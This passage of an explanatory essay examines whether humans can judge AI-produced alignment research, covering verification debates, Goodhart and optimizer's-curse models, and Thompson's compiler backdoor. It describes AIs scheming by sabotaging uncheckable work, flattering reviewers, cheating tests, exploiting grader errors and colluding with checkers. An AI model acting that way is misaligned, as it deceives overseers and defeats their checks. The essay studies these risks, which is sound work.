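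Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about what would count as evidence. Christiano says it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, and he expects AIs to supply such reports. He asked for examples of holes that remain hard to recognise after someone points them out. In some entries he had looked at from a contest for malicious programs that look innocent, he found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases even if they were common. He points to juries, whose unreliability suggests that jurors can be unable to verify a real flaw in one side's case even after the other side's lawyer exposes it. Christiano suggests studying fields where the truth eventually comes out. For instance, two people can argue about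 whether a program has a hole, and then one of them can try to break in.

### Knowing what to look for

Another of Wentworth's objections applies even when nobody is trying to deceive the judge. He argues that the bulk of the difficulty in most fields is working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. Someone who hires a hacker can see whether the hack works, but a good hacker also cares whether other people can understand the code and modify it later. A client who doesn't know to ask about this may be satisfied with bad work.

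Another participant in the debate gives the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent years discovering the kinds of attack that a cipher has to resist. He guesses that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Experts can judge a new cipher relatively quickly because earlier cryptographers did most of the work of learning how, but they still can't prove that AES is secure. Alignment is a young field, so its reviewers have much less earlier work to draw on.

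Christiano still thinks that judging work is easier than producing it in practically every field. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that he could never have had himself, and it is much easier to see that general relativity explains the known phenomena than to invent it. Christiano believes the same of philosophy papers and alignment ideas, though he concedes that the evidence there is less objective. He adds that judging a machine-learking paper takes more information than the paper usually contains, such as an independent replication or access to the code. He calls the judge's advantage completely clear for computer chips if the judge can run experiments on them and not only read about them.

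In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that he and Christiano differ mainly over whether solutions are generally easy to verify. If he assumed they were, most of his views about AI would resemble Christiano's, and delegating alignment research to AIs would make sense to him. He doubts the assumption partly because of the goods in his own house. If buyers could easily verify quality, he would expect far fewer opportunities for cheap improvement. A reader replied that unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator hardly matter unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

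The reader is right that "verification is easier than generation" and "verification is easy" are different claims. Leike's plan needs more than the first. If a discovery takes an expert ten years and checking it takes one year, checking is ten times easier but still too slow for someone who has to decide within a week.

Leike distinguishes a strong version of his claim from a weak one. On the strong version, people can judge alignment proposals well enough never to accept a bad one. It doesn't matter much if they also reject many good ones, because an AI can generate more. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. A judge who accepts no unsound proposals and one in ten of the sound ones ends up with one sound proposal, and she can ask for another thousand if she needs a second. But if she also accepts one in a hundred of the unsound proposals, she ends up with about ten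 bad ones for every good one, and asking for more proposals does not improve that ratio.

Leike thinks the strong version is unlikely to be true, though he is less sure about the first AIs that can do useful alignment research. According to the weak version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Researchers call such assistance "scalable oversight". It includes breaking an evaluation into smaller tasks and having AIs debate a piece of work's merits in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques can make up for every lack of expertise. For example, a huge team of ordinary crowd workers would be poorly placed to evaluate new string theory, even in small portions and with AIs debating the relevant points. But he adds that an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and that evaluating research at that level should be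 considerably easier than evaluating research far beyond it.

### Why researchers trust one another

In the debate over Leike's plan, one participant argued that if people cannot recognise good alignment proposals, they are in serious trouble even if no AI writes any, because they will struggle to convince one another that any human proposal is worth adopting. Carlsmith makes the related point that anyone who thinks humans could solve the problem unaided is already assuming that humans would recognise a solution.

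But he adds that the assumption covers only research by humans, where readers usually have evidence of honest effort that they may lack for an AI. Wentworth says that someone who writes her own proposal can observe how she arrived at it, so she can trust the process as well as the output. One reader said that human proposals may contain honest errors but have rarely been selected for looking right while being wrong.

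Honest errors can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Kempe was not trying to mislead anyone, and his readers were experts in a field where checking is unusually easy. Evidence of good intentions makes some kinds of error less likely, but it doesn't make a subtle mistake easier to find.

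An AI's research can also go wrong in ways that fall between honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage. Carlsmith discusses AIs that cheat on their tests and AIs that tell reviewers what they want to hear. For example, a company might ask an AI for an overall plan for building more capable systems. The AI might offer a plan that matches the company's biases about how AI works, and the plan would then fail. The reviewers would struggle to notice the errors because they share them. Carlsmith also describes cluelessness, in which a reviewer reads the work and has no idea what to think of it. She at least knows that she can't judge it, so she can decline to rely on it.

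Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is good. If a laboratory trains an AI to match top experts, it has to decide whose opinion defines "top". An AI trained on one school's ratings may produce research that the school admires and its critics consider worthless, and an outsider would not learn much about the research's quality from either group's opinion.

### Three kinds of field

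How much a reviewer must rely on the author's motives depends on what else she can use to judge the proposal. Carlsmith divides fields into three broad kinds.

In a "number go up" field, researchers can tell from a precise measurement whether their work succeeded. His standard example is how well a language model predicts text from the internet. Some alignment research is similar, since a lab can measure how often a model flatters its users or cheats on tests and try to reduce the rate.

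In normal science, such as most of biology and physics, researchers also have to ask whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. These questions are less precise, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them. He gives two reasons. Researchers can test an interpretation by making a prediction and running another experiment, and they can use mathematics and other formal methods, including, at the extreme, machine-checked proofs. Fields that lack these aids seem weaker. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

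In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about the work, and they never see the answer. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. He thinks careful thought provides some evidence in these fields, but the long-lasting disagreements make him wary of relying on it.

The kinds differ in what a judge can use when she needs to decide, and a difficult theory can fall into any of them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could test its predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in his sense. A question can also change kind over time. Early papers proposing that AIs debate each other in front of a human judge were conceptual because no AI could yet debate well enough for a useful experiment, but researchers can now run such experiments.

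The flattery proposal contains all three kinds of claim. A laboratory can measure whether the method halves the rate of flattery. It can also test the proposed explanation, for instance by removing the supposed cause from the training data and seeing whether flattery disappears. The claim that the method will still work in far more capable systems is conceptual for now. A reviewer might reasonably accept the measurement from any source that lets her repeat it, but want to know a good deal about the author before acting on the conceptual claim.

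Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP mainly requires experimental work, much of which people can judge. He expects the whole route to a safe superintelligence to also require threat models, overall strategies and other work that nobody can test before relying on it. Even the argument that a particular AI is safe enough to use as a researcher would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many experimental results into one assessment of risk.

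### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Researchers can test how well experts judge ideas from reading them by asking experts to rate the ideas, having somebody carry the ideas out, and comparing the ratings with the results. Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. Earlier work had found that expert reviewers could rate a language model's research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than a hundred hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

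The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four reported measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). The AI ideas lost the lead they had as proposals, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers who saw only the proposals had therefore overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. It would have been reasonable to expect more from a human idea than from an AI idea with the same proposal score.

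In this situation, a proposal's origin should affect how much a judge trusts it. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers prevents prejudice, but here it also hid a fact that would have improved their predictions. One possible explanation, which doesn't involve deception, is that experienced researchers drop ideas they expect to fail in practice, while the model had mostly learned what a promising proposal looks like. The model dates from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of current AIs' ideas. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who were experts in the field but could not tell from the proposals which source's ideas would disappoint them.

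In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The authors had already worked on the same questions, so they knew what to look for, which Wentworth considers most of the difficulty. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly.

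Two papers are far too few to estimate how often AI research fails. The authors may also have preferred their own approach, as researchers often do. Still, the study shows that an AI can do all the engineering in a project without producing research that a specialist will accept. A reviewer who checks only whether the code runs would miss that difference. Judges like these are rarely available, since people usually give research to an AI to answer questions that nobody has already worked through.

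Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) reduced the need for expert opinion by having AIs mitigate ten alignment failures, chosen so that the results could be scored by measurement. A judge can see whether the score improved without finding the proposed method convincing or even understanding it. The experiment belongs mostly to Carlsmith's first kind of field, so success would not establish that the same AI can be trusted to say which failures matter most.

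A measurement also covers only what somebody chose to measure. Imagine a test of 200 questions in which the user suggests a right answer to half and a wrong answer to the other half. Whenever the chatbot rejects a wrong suggestion, it answers correctly. At first it agrees with 95 of the 100 right suggestions and 60 of the 100 wrong ones, so it gives 135 correct answers. After training with a new method proposed by an AI, it agrees with only 10 wrong suggestions, but also with only 40 right ones. If flattery is measured by agreement with wrong suggestions, it has fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, but the number of correct answers has also fallen, to 130. Evaluators would miss this drop unless they thought to count the responses to right suggestions too.

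### Extending trust to work that nobody can test

A good record on measurable problems might justify some trust in the same AI's conceptual work. Carlsmith treats this as a question about generalization, meaning how an AI that does well where people can check its work will behave where they can't. Researchers could study the AI's behaviour in many settings. For example, they could let it work on questions whose answers they know but reviewers do not, and see whether its work gets worse when the reviewers are easier to fool. They could also examine what happens inside the AI.

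Carlsmith also considers training an AI to imitate a particular researcher, whom he calls Bob. If the AI's work reliably resembles Bob's on subjects that people can check, they might trust it to do so on other subjects. They would then extend their trust in Bob to the AI, provided the imitation holds up outside its training examples. Nobody knows whether it would, or whether any single researcher has written enough to train such an AI, but Carlsmith thinks experiments could help answer both questions.

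Carlsmith would therefore hand over experimental alignment research to AIs first, because people can judge much of it by its results. Those AIs could then run large numbers of experiments on methods for judging the rest of the work. They could measure which kinds of AI assistance help people spot bad arguments, and look for better ways to predict how an AI will behave on work that nobody can check. Commercial pressure should help too, since a drug company that wants an AI to propose cancer treatments also needs to know whether the proposals are good. But Carlsmith warns that the solutions may arrive too late if AI progress is fast, and that mistakes in other fields may do less damage than mistakes in alignment research.

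A scheming AI could undermine the whole sequence by doing excellent work on everything people can check and sabotaging the rest. Its good record would be real, but it wouldn't help people judge the work they can't check, which is where they most need help. Carlsmith first recommends that developers who find themselves relying on such an AI look for a different plan. If they use it anyway, he recommends giving it only work they can check very thoroughly, preventing it from doing harm in other ways, and aiming the research at ruling out scheming in its successors. He is more optimistic about getting safe experimental work from a schemer than safe conceptual work, because an experiment gives the judge evidence besides the AI's own account.

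## A plan from a system more capable than its judge

A reviewer who can't judge a research proposal can ask someone who knows the subject better, unless the proposal comes from a system that knows it better than anyone. Soares is thinking of such systems when he dismisses review of the output, one of his three possible grounds for confidence before a launch. He considers an extreme task, in which an AI does something drastic enough to end the period when somebody might build an AI that kills everyone. He thinks people can't reliably judge a plan for a task of that size, and he gives two examples.

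In the first case, the plan is an enormous string of bits that will control the AI's machines. Somebody decodes it and finds instructions for making long strands of DNA, which supposedly code for a protein factory that can build a general-purpose molecular-scale factory. To approve the plan, the judge has to confirm that the DNA does this and nothing else. Comparing it with known genes helps only where the AI has reused them. A laboratory could make a sample and watch the factory work, but the DNA might have a second function that appears only under other conditions, and making the sample would itself carry out a dangerous part of the plan.

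The plan in the second example is easy to read. The AI proposes to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, design a protein factory, and keep experimenting until it can build molecular machines that do something good. Soares says a real plan is more like a tree than a story, because each step depends on the results of earlier experiments. With ten experiments and four possible results for each, there are about a million paths through the plan, and the AI hasn't yet decided what to do on most of them. Anyone who accepts the plan is trusting the AI's later reasoning and its idea of what counts as good, and the plan's text gives little evidence about either.

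The judge could ask the AI to come back for approval after every experiment, and would then face ten decisions instead of a million paths. This would solve much of the problem in the second example, but it would slow the work. One of the ten decisions might still be whether to make a strand of DNA that nobody understands.

### Powerful plans and checkable plans

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Yudkowsky argues more generally that people can't check any "pivotal" AI output well enough to use it safely. He calls an act pivotal if it would prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stand-in example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

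Yudkowsky reaches this conclusion in three steps. A more capable AI considers options that people don't think of. Its actions affect what people care about through the real world, which people only partly understand. And if people couldn't have made the plan themselves, it must rely on something they don't know, so they don't know enough to work out all its effects. He adds that an AI whose actions people can fully foresee must be much weaker than they are in that domain. People couldn't guarantee that they would foresee everything done by even an equally clever human who was trying to fool them.

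He illustrates this with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have inspected every part of the design and still not understood why cold air would come out, because the machine relies on physical laws they had never heard of. They could have built one and felt the cold air, but a test like that reveals only the effects that people think to look for and that appear in time. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930. The engineers understood the machines, but chemists first warned in 1974 that the escaping gas could destroy the ozone layer.

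Yudkowsky's claim is about pivotal acts, so it is narrower than "people can't check the work of a more capable system". People can trust a machine-checked proof without being able to follow it, for example, but a theorem doesn't stop a careless company from building a dangerous AI, so it isn't pivotal in his sense. The claim matters most if safety depends on one decisive act. Yudkowsky thinks it does, because a cautious developer who builds only weak, safe systems leaves somebody else to build a strong one soon afterwards. Someone who expects many smaller measures to be enough, such as better computer security and better tests for dangerous behaviour, can hope to check each of them separately.

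### Approving a player without knowing its moves

People sometimes have good reason to rely on a system whose choices they can't foresee. IBM's programmers could not have predicted the moves with which their chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The entry *Vinge's Principle* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment and mathematics, explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making them. So in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* traces the idea to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who expected forecasts to fail once people create intelligences greater than their own.

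As a reader objected, a person could in theory work out Deep Blue's moves with pencil and paper by following its program one line at a time. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so somebody who examined one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. The principle therefore still holds for judges with limited time.

The programmers expected Deep Blue to play well even though they didn't know what moves it would make. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection* (2016), describes their belief as abstract but well justified. They knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and could infer that it was trying to win and was good at it. An AI that designs its own successor likewise has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do. Carlsmith calls this kind of judgment process-focused evaluation. It was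 unusually easy for chess, because the rules define exactly what winning is and the programmers had written the search themselves. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good outcome for the world, and developers train today's AIs instead of writing out their reasoning by hand.

A judge may recognise a good move that she could never have found herself, and Vinge's principle doesn't rule this out. A club player, for example, may replay a grandmaster's combination and see that it forces checkmate. Soares's argument requires a stronger condition, which Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls "strong cognitive uncontainability". Under this condition, people don't know all the rules of a domain and so might not recognise the AI's solution even if somebody described it to them in advance. Chess doesn't meet the condition because its players know all the rules, but biologists don't know all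 the rules of a cell, and Arbital lists human psychology as another domain where unknown rules are likely.

### Choosing the plan with the highest score

A judge can also go wrong about a plan she understands, if somebody selected it because she would like it. This difficulty and that of following a plan can occur separately. For example, a traveller who books the best-reviewed of 500 hotels understands what a hotel is, but has partly selected for generous reviewers. A plan drawn at random from a pile of incomprehensible ones may be impossible to follow, but nobody chose it to impress the judge.

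A simple model shows the effect of selection. Let each plan have a true value V, with 0 for an average plan, and let the judge give it a score of V + X, where X is her error. Both V and X are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, uses the same model for a research team that tests 2,000 interventions in noisy trials. Since V and X vary equally, neither is likelier to be responsible for a high score, and on average each supplies half of it:

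E[V | score] = score / 2.

The best score among 10 plans averages about 2.2, and the winning plan is worth about 1.1. Among 1,000 plans, the best score averages about 4.6, and the winner is worth about 2.3. The judge overrates the winner by more in the larger search, but that winner is still better than the one from the smaller search. Her errors leave her with worse plans than she would have found with perfect judgement, which would be worth 1.5 among 10 and 3.2 among 1,000.

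The overrating occurs even though the judge isn't biased for or against any particular plan, because a plan is more likely to win if her error favoured it. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the "optimizer's curse". *Optimizer's curse* gives a smaller example with three options that are all worth zero. With estimates as noisy as the judge's, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

The standard remedy, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule before choosing. In the model this means halving every score, which corrects the judge's expectations but leaves the same plan ranked first. If she is more reliable about some plans than others, the correction can also change her choice. Suppose she gives a familiar plan a score of 2, with a typical error of 0.5, and an exotic plan a score of 4, with a typical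 error of 3. The corrected scores are 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 and 4 / 10 = 0.4, so she should take the familiar plan. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper in which Denrell and Liu found that, under such conditions, the top performer can predictably be the wrong choice.

But the remedy works only if she knows how large her errors tend to be. A search over a very wide range of plans will also find the ones she is wrongly confident about.

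### When harder search stops helping

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million plans. Suppose instead that her errors are normally distributed for 999 plans in 1,000, but the remaining plan hits a blind spot, and she overrates it by at least 100 points, sometimes by thousands or millions. Such plans are no better or worse than others on average. If a search turns up any of them, the one with the largest error wins, and its average value is 0, the same as for a plan picked at random.

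| Plans searched | Chance that none hits the blind spot | Value of the winner, normal errors | Value of the winner, rare huge errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With the rare huge errors, searching 1,000 plans gives a worse result than searching 10, and searching 10,000 is about as good as choosing at random. But the winning score keeps rising, so a judge who looks only at scores will think the search is going extremely well.

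*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, describes the same rise and fall for smoother distributions. A sum of two normal quantities usually becomes large because both are fairly large. When one of them has a heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are less rare, a very large sum is usually due to one huge value of that quantity. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then as the required score t rises,

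E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V],

so in the limit the selected plans are no better than average. If the tail of the errors is lighter than any exponential curve, as with normal errors, and there is no upper limit to how good a plan can be, the expected value of the selected plans grows without limit.

Experiments can partly settle which case applies to real judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that developers train on people's ratings to score an AI's answers. In the most realistic test, one of them scored 16,000 texts by a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for texts that the model would overrate found only modest scores. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors have light tails. Both models were small, and other judges may have blind spots that these tests would not reveal.

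Developers who train a chatbot with a reward model often guard against the model's errors by penalising the chatbot for departing from its earlier behaviour. The penalty offers little protection if the errors have heavy tails. A chatbot could answer as before 9,999 times in 10,000, and once give an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average score would rise by 100, although its behaviour would hardly have changed and it would be no more useful.

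In the table, the plans that hit the blind spot were otherwise ordinary. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's essay found it implausible that a judge's errors would be independent of a plan's value in this way. An expert usually forms a sensible opinion of an honest alignment proposal, but one full of superhumanly clever manipulation could mislead her completely, and there is little reason to expect manipulative proposals to be average in other ways. If the plans that hit the blind spot are worth −5 on average, the winner among 1,000 plans is worth −2.3 and the winner among 10,000 is worth −5. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case where the least valuable options have the largest errors, so maximizing the measure minimizes the goal.

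*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a rule of thumb for this danger. If ρ is the correlation between a measure and the goal, and the errors have thick tails, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than the top √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is 48%, so a judge should select roughly the top half or more. To select only the top 1% safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995.

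Better judgement about the best plans can even make selection worse. A comment on the essay by Thomas and Kwa describes a judge who is exactly right about plans worth more than 1 or less than −1, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 about all the others. A score above 6 then almost always belongs to an ordinary plan that she has overrated, because plans truly worth that much are more than a million times rarer. After a long search, the highest-scoring plan is nearly always worth less than 1. If she had been equally unreliable about every plan, the highest-scoring of 1,000 would have been worth about 1.4.

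A judge who knows that her errors have heavy tails should be suspicious of very high scores. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) discusses statistical results in which a sufficiently extreme reading counts as an outlier. In the example from the table, she could avoid the blind spot by rejecting every plan that scores above 10. But real errors can be any size, and an AI that knows the limit can aim just below it. Systems called quantilizers pick at random from the better plans instead of taking the top one, so a rare blind spot is less likely to determine the choice.

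### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which can occur together.

The effect in the model with normal errors is called regressional Goodhart. Anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable. The results in the table's last column are much worse, but they are also an example of regressional Goodhart because the errors are still independent of true value.

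In extremal Goodhart, selecting on a measure leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. Similarly, a judge who learned to rate plans by reading human ones may give worthless ratings to plans that no human would write.

Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody intervenes on a sign of quality and breaks its connection to quality. If good plans have usually come with a long list of risks, and a company then orders its AI to include one in every plan, the list no longer indicates quality.

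In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the judge's choice of measure. An AI that wants a particular kind of plan to win could put whatever impresses the judge into plans of that kind and leave it out of the rest. When the judge picks the highest-scoring plan, she picks the kind the AI wanted.

A judge who looks only at the winning plan may not be able to tell which mechanism produced it, but the mechanism greatly affects how reliable the score is. Suppose three AIs each search 1,000 plans drawn from the model with normally distributed errors. The first knows the plans' true values and picks the best one. The second picks the plan the judge scores highest. The third knows the judge's errors and picks the plan she will overrate most.

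| What the AI selects for | Average score | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| The judge's score | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| The judge's error | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The first and third AIs get the same average score, so the judge has to know something about their aims to tell them apart. If she compares the scores of all three, she will usually prefer the second AI, although the first one's plan is better.

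### Should an AI aim for high evaluations?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022, partly in an essay with Garrett Baker, that developers should not build AIs that aim for high evaluations. Suppose people want an AI to make an enormous number of diamonds. A common design combines an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. The developers train the actor to want high grades. Turner points out that even if this training succeeds perfectly, the actor doesn't care about diamonds. If a plan would make the grader predict ten million diamonds while producing none, the actor will prefer it to an honest plan with a lower grade.

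He compares two imaginary children. One mother makes her child care about working hard and behaving well. The other makes her child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. At first the children act alike. Then the second child works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher marks to plans that involve the gym, so he studies less and spends more time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors in her judgement, and eventually an argument or a string of scribbles that would make her give him the highest possible mark. The first child has no reason to look for ways to mislead his mother's judgement.

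Turner objects to making a high grade the AI's goal, because one part of the system then works to fool another part. He compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. He doesn't object to every use of evaluation. A person might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He is using an evaluation, but his aim is to have fun. Developers can also use grades during training to produce an AI that cares about diamonds.

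Turner thinks there is about a 95% chance that developers fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He thinks evaluating a plan isn't easier than producing one when the producer knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to exploit that. He expects the same problem even with goals as simple as planting flowers or moving a strawberry. After a reader pointed out that nothing can fool a grader that accepts only one fixed plan, Turner restricted his claim to plans that people couldn't have specified themselves, which are also the plans that Yudkowsky considers uncheckable.

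Another critic compared the situation to charitable funding, where grant-makers read proposals written to win money, and nobody concludes that grant-making is hopeless. Turner replied that grant-makers have to deal with the applicants who exist and should make their evaluations harder to fool, but that someone designing a system from scratch can choose not to include such applicants.

Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, accepted that AIs searching for high evaluations pose a serious risk, but asked what the alternative was and why it would be safer. An AI with values of its own can have the wrong ones. The first mother might accidentally raise a child who values doing hard things, enrols in increasingly hard courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Or developers who think they are teaching an AI to value diamonds might reward it for plans that lead to pretty, transparent rocks, and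 the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

In the numerical model, the first AI had an advantage because its values were exactly right. If its idea of a good plan were as inaccurate as the judge's scores, its best plan among 1,000 would also be worth 2.3. Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers in imperfect and changeable ways, and the results are mostly fine, whereas a single hugely overrated plan is enough to ruin a search for high grades. Shah replies that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the actor can't find and exploit its errors.

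A third participant argued that an AI that seeks high grades will want to manipulate the grader even if its training goes as planned. Shah considered this comparison unfair, because if everything goes as planned, the grader is perfect and the AI can't manipulate it. If people allow for mistakes in the grader, they should also allow for mistakes in the values that developers instil in the other design. Both designs can then end in disaster, because the AI that seeks high grades can trick the grader and the AI with the wrong values can take people's resources for aims they don't share.

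Shah also has a broader idea of evaluation than Soares's DNA example suggests. On his view, people can accurately evaluate a plan without foreseeing its effects, provided that they can learn enough about the AI's thinking. A judge might see that the AI made its plan in the normal way, to serve people's goals, and be justifiably confident that the consequences would be good. Soares would classify this evidence as understanding the AI's thinking instead of reviewing its output, so on this point they differ mostly about words. But Soares doubts that people will get such evidence, because developers barely understand the inner workings of the AIs they train.

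The third participant asked why people who understood an AI that well wouldn't simply give it the right values. Shah answered that people don't fully know what they want. They might prefer an AI that only does some scientific work, or one that helps them reflect on what to want. He would rather build such an AI to follow their evaluations. Both agreed that it isn't obvious which design is more promising.

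### Stopping at the level of experts

Leike and Carlsmith avoid part of the problem by asking less of the first AIs. An alignment MVP would do research at the level of top human experts instead of carrying out a pivotal act, so other experts should be able to follow most of its plans.

Selection remains a problem even when an AI only matches the experts. A thousand copies of it can write a thousand plans, and choosing the one with the highest score also selects for the judge's errors. The usual answer is to let other AIs help her. In the model with normal errors, halving her errors raises the value of the top-scoring plan among 1,000 from 2.3 to 2.9. Help with blind spots could matter much more, but only if the critic doesn't share them. If a critic exposes 99% of the plans that she would wildly overrate, and she discards them, the top-scoring plan among 10,000 is worth about 2.5 instead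 of nothing.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AI helpers to fail for a different reason. In his example, one AI designs a molecular machine and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design, so both AIs would gain and humanity would lose. But the checker would have to verify that commitment, which Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences can't do. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in the machine, and the checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs. That version requires a superhuman checker. Neither argument shows that AIs at the level of human experts would be useless as critics, though such AIs could still collude in cruder ways.

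In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agrees that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore not mainly about how much is at stake.

Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that review can't make people safe holds only if safety depends on a plan that experts can't follow, people need that plan before they have better ways to judge it, and they can't recover from a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the last condition, because people can learn from a weaker system's failures but might not survive the first failure of a sufficiently powerful one.

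The optimists' argument assumes that AI will stay at roughly the level of human experts for long enough, and that research from that period will make the next systems' plans easier to judge. It also assumes critics whose blind spots differ from the judge's and that don't collude with the AI they are checking. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* questions the first assumption. The commenter thinks it may be difficult to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet significantly more competent than humans, and that a jump to superintelligence could follow unless somebody interrupts it.

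Soares says his pessimism assumes early systems could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He finds a smoother, slower transition hard to picture, so he admits he is not a good person to ask what could justify confidence in an AI during one.

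## A program or dataset that looks clean but comes from a compromised source

The DNA in Soares's example was hard to judge because nobody could work out everything it did. But even a program that people understand perfectly can mislead them if somebody has tampered with the tools that made it. Suppose the hospital's reviewers read all two hundred lines of the dosing program and make no mistakes. The text they read is called source code. Another program, the compiler, translates it into machine code, the string of numbers that the hospital's computers run. If the compiler adds an instruction to double every dose after a certain date, patients will get double doses, and nobody will find the reason in the source code.

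### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained how to build such a compiler in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He describes two changes to a compiler for the programming language C. When the compiler processes Unix's login program, the first change adds code that accepts a password of Thompson's choice as well as the user's own, so he can log in as anybody.

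Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change. But the C compiler is written in C, so people use the existing compiler to compile the next one. Thompson's second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code. He compiles the altered source code once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source code. From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source code produces another tampered compiler, and compiling the login program's clean source code produces a login program that accepts the secret password.

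Thompson gives an innocent example of how a compiler can retain something that its source code lacks. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab character, whose code number is 11. Somebody has to put the number 11 in the compiler's source code once and compile it. They can then replace the 11 in the source code with \v, because the existing compiler fills in the number whenever it compiles a new version.

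Testing the login program would not help much. If the secret password had eight lower-case letters, a tester who tried one password a second could need 6,600 years to find it. A reviewer could read the machine code, but would need a program to display it, and somebody might have tampered with that program too. Thompson notes that he could have hidden the change in other tools or even in the hardware's built-in code, and that such changes are harder to detect the lower the level of the code they are in.

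The moral of Ken Thompson's lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" is "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Its subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. But in his example, the people who wrote the login program did nothing wrong, so the user also has to trust whoever made the compiler, and whoever made the compiler that compiled it.

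### Comparing independent compilers

David A. Wheeler found a less demanding answer than writing everything oneself. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second compiler to check a suspect one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be what results when it compiles its own source code. The check then has three steps:

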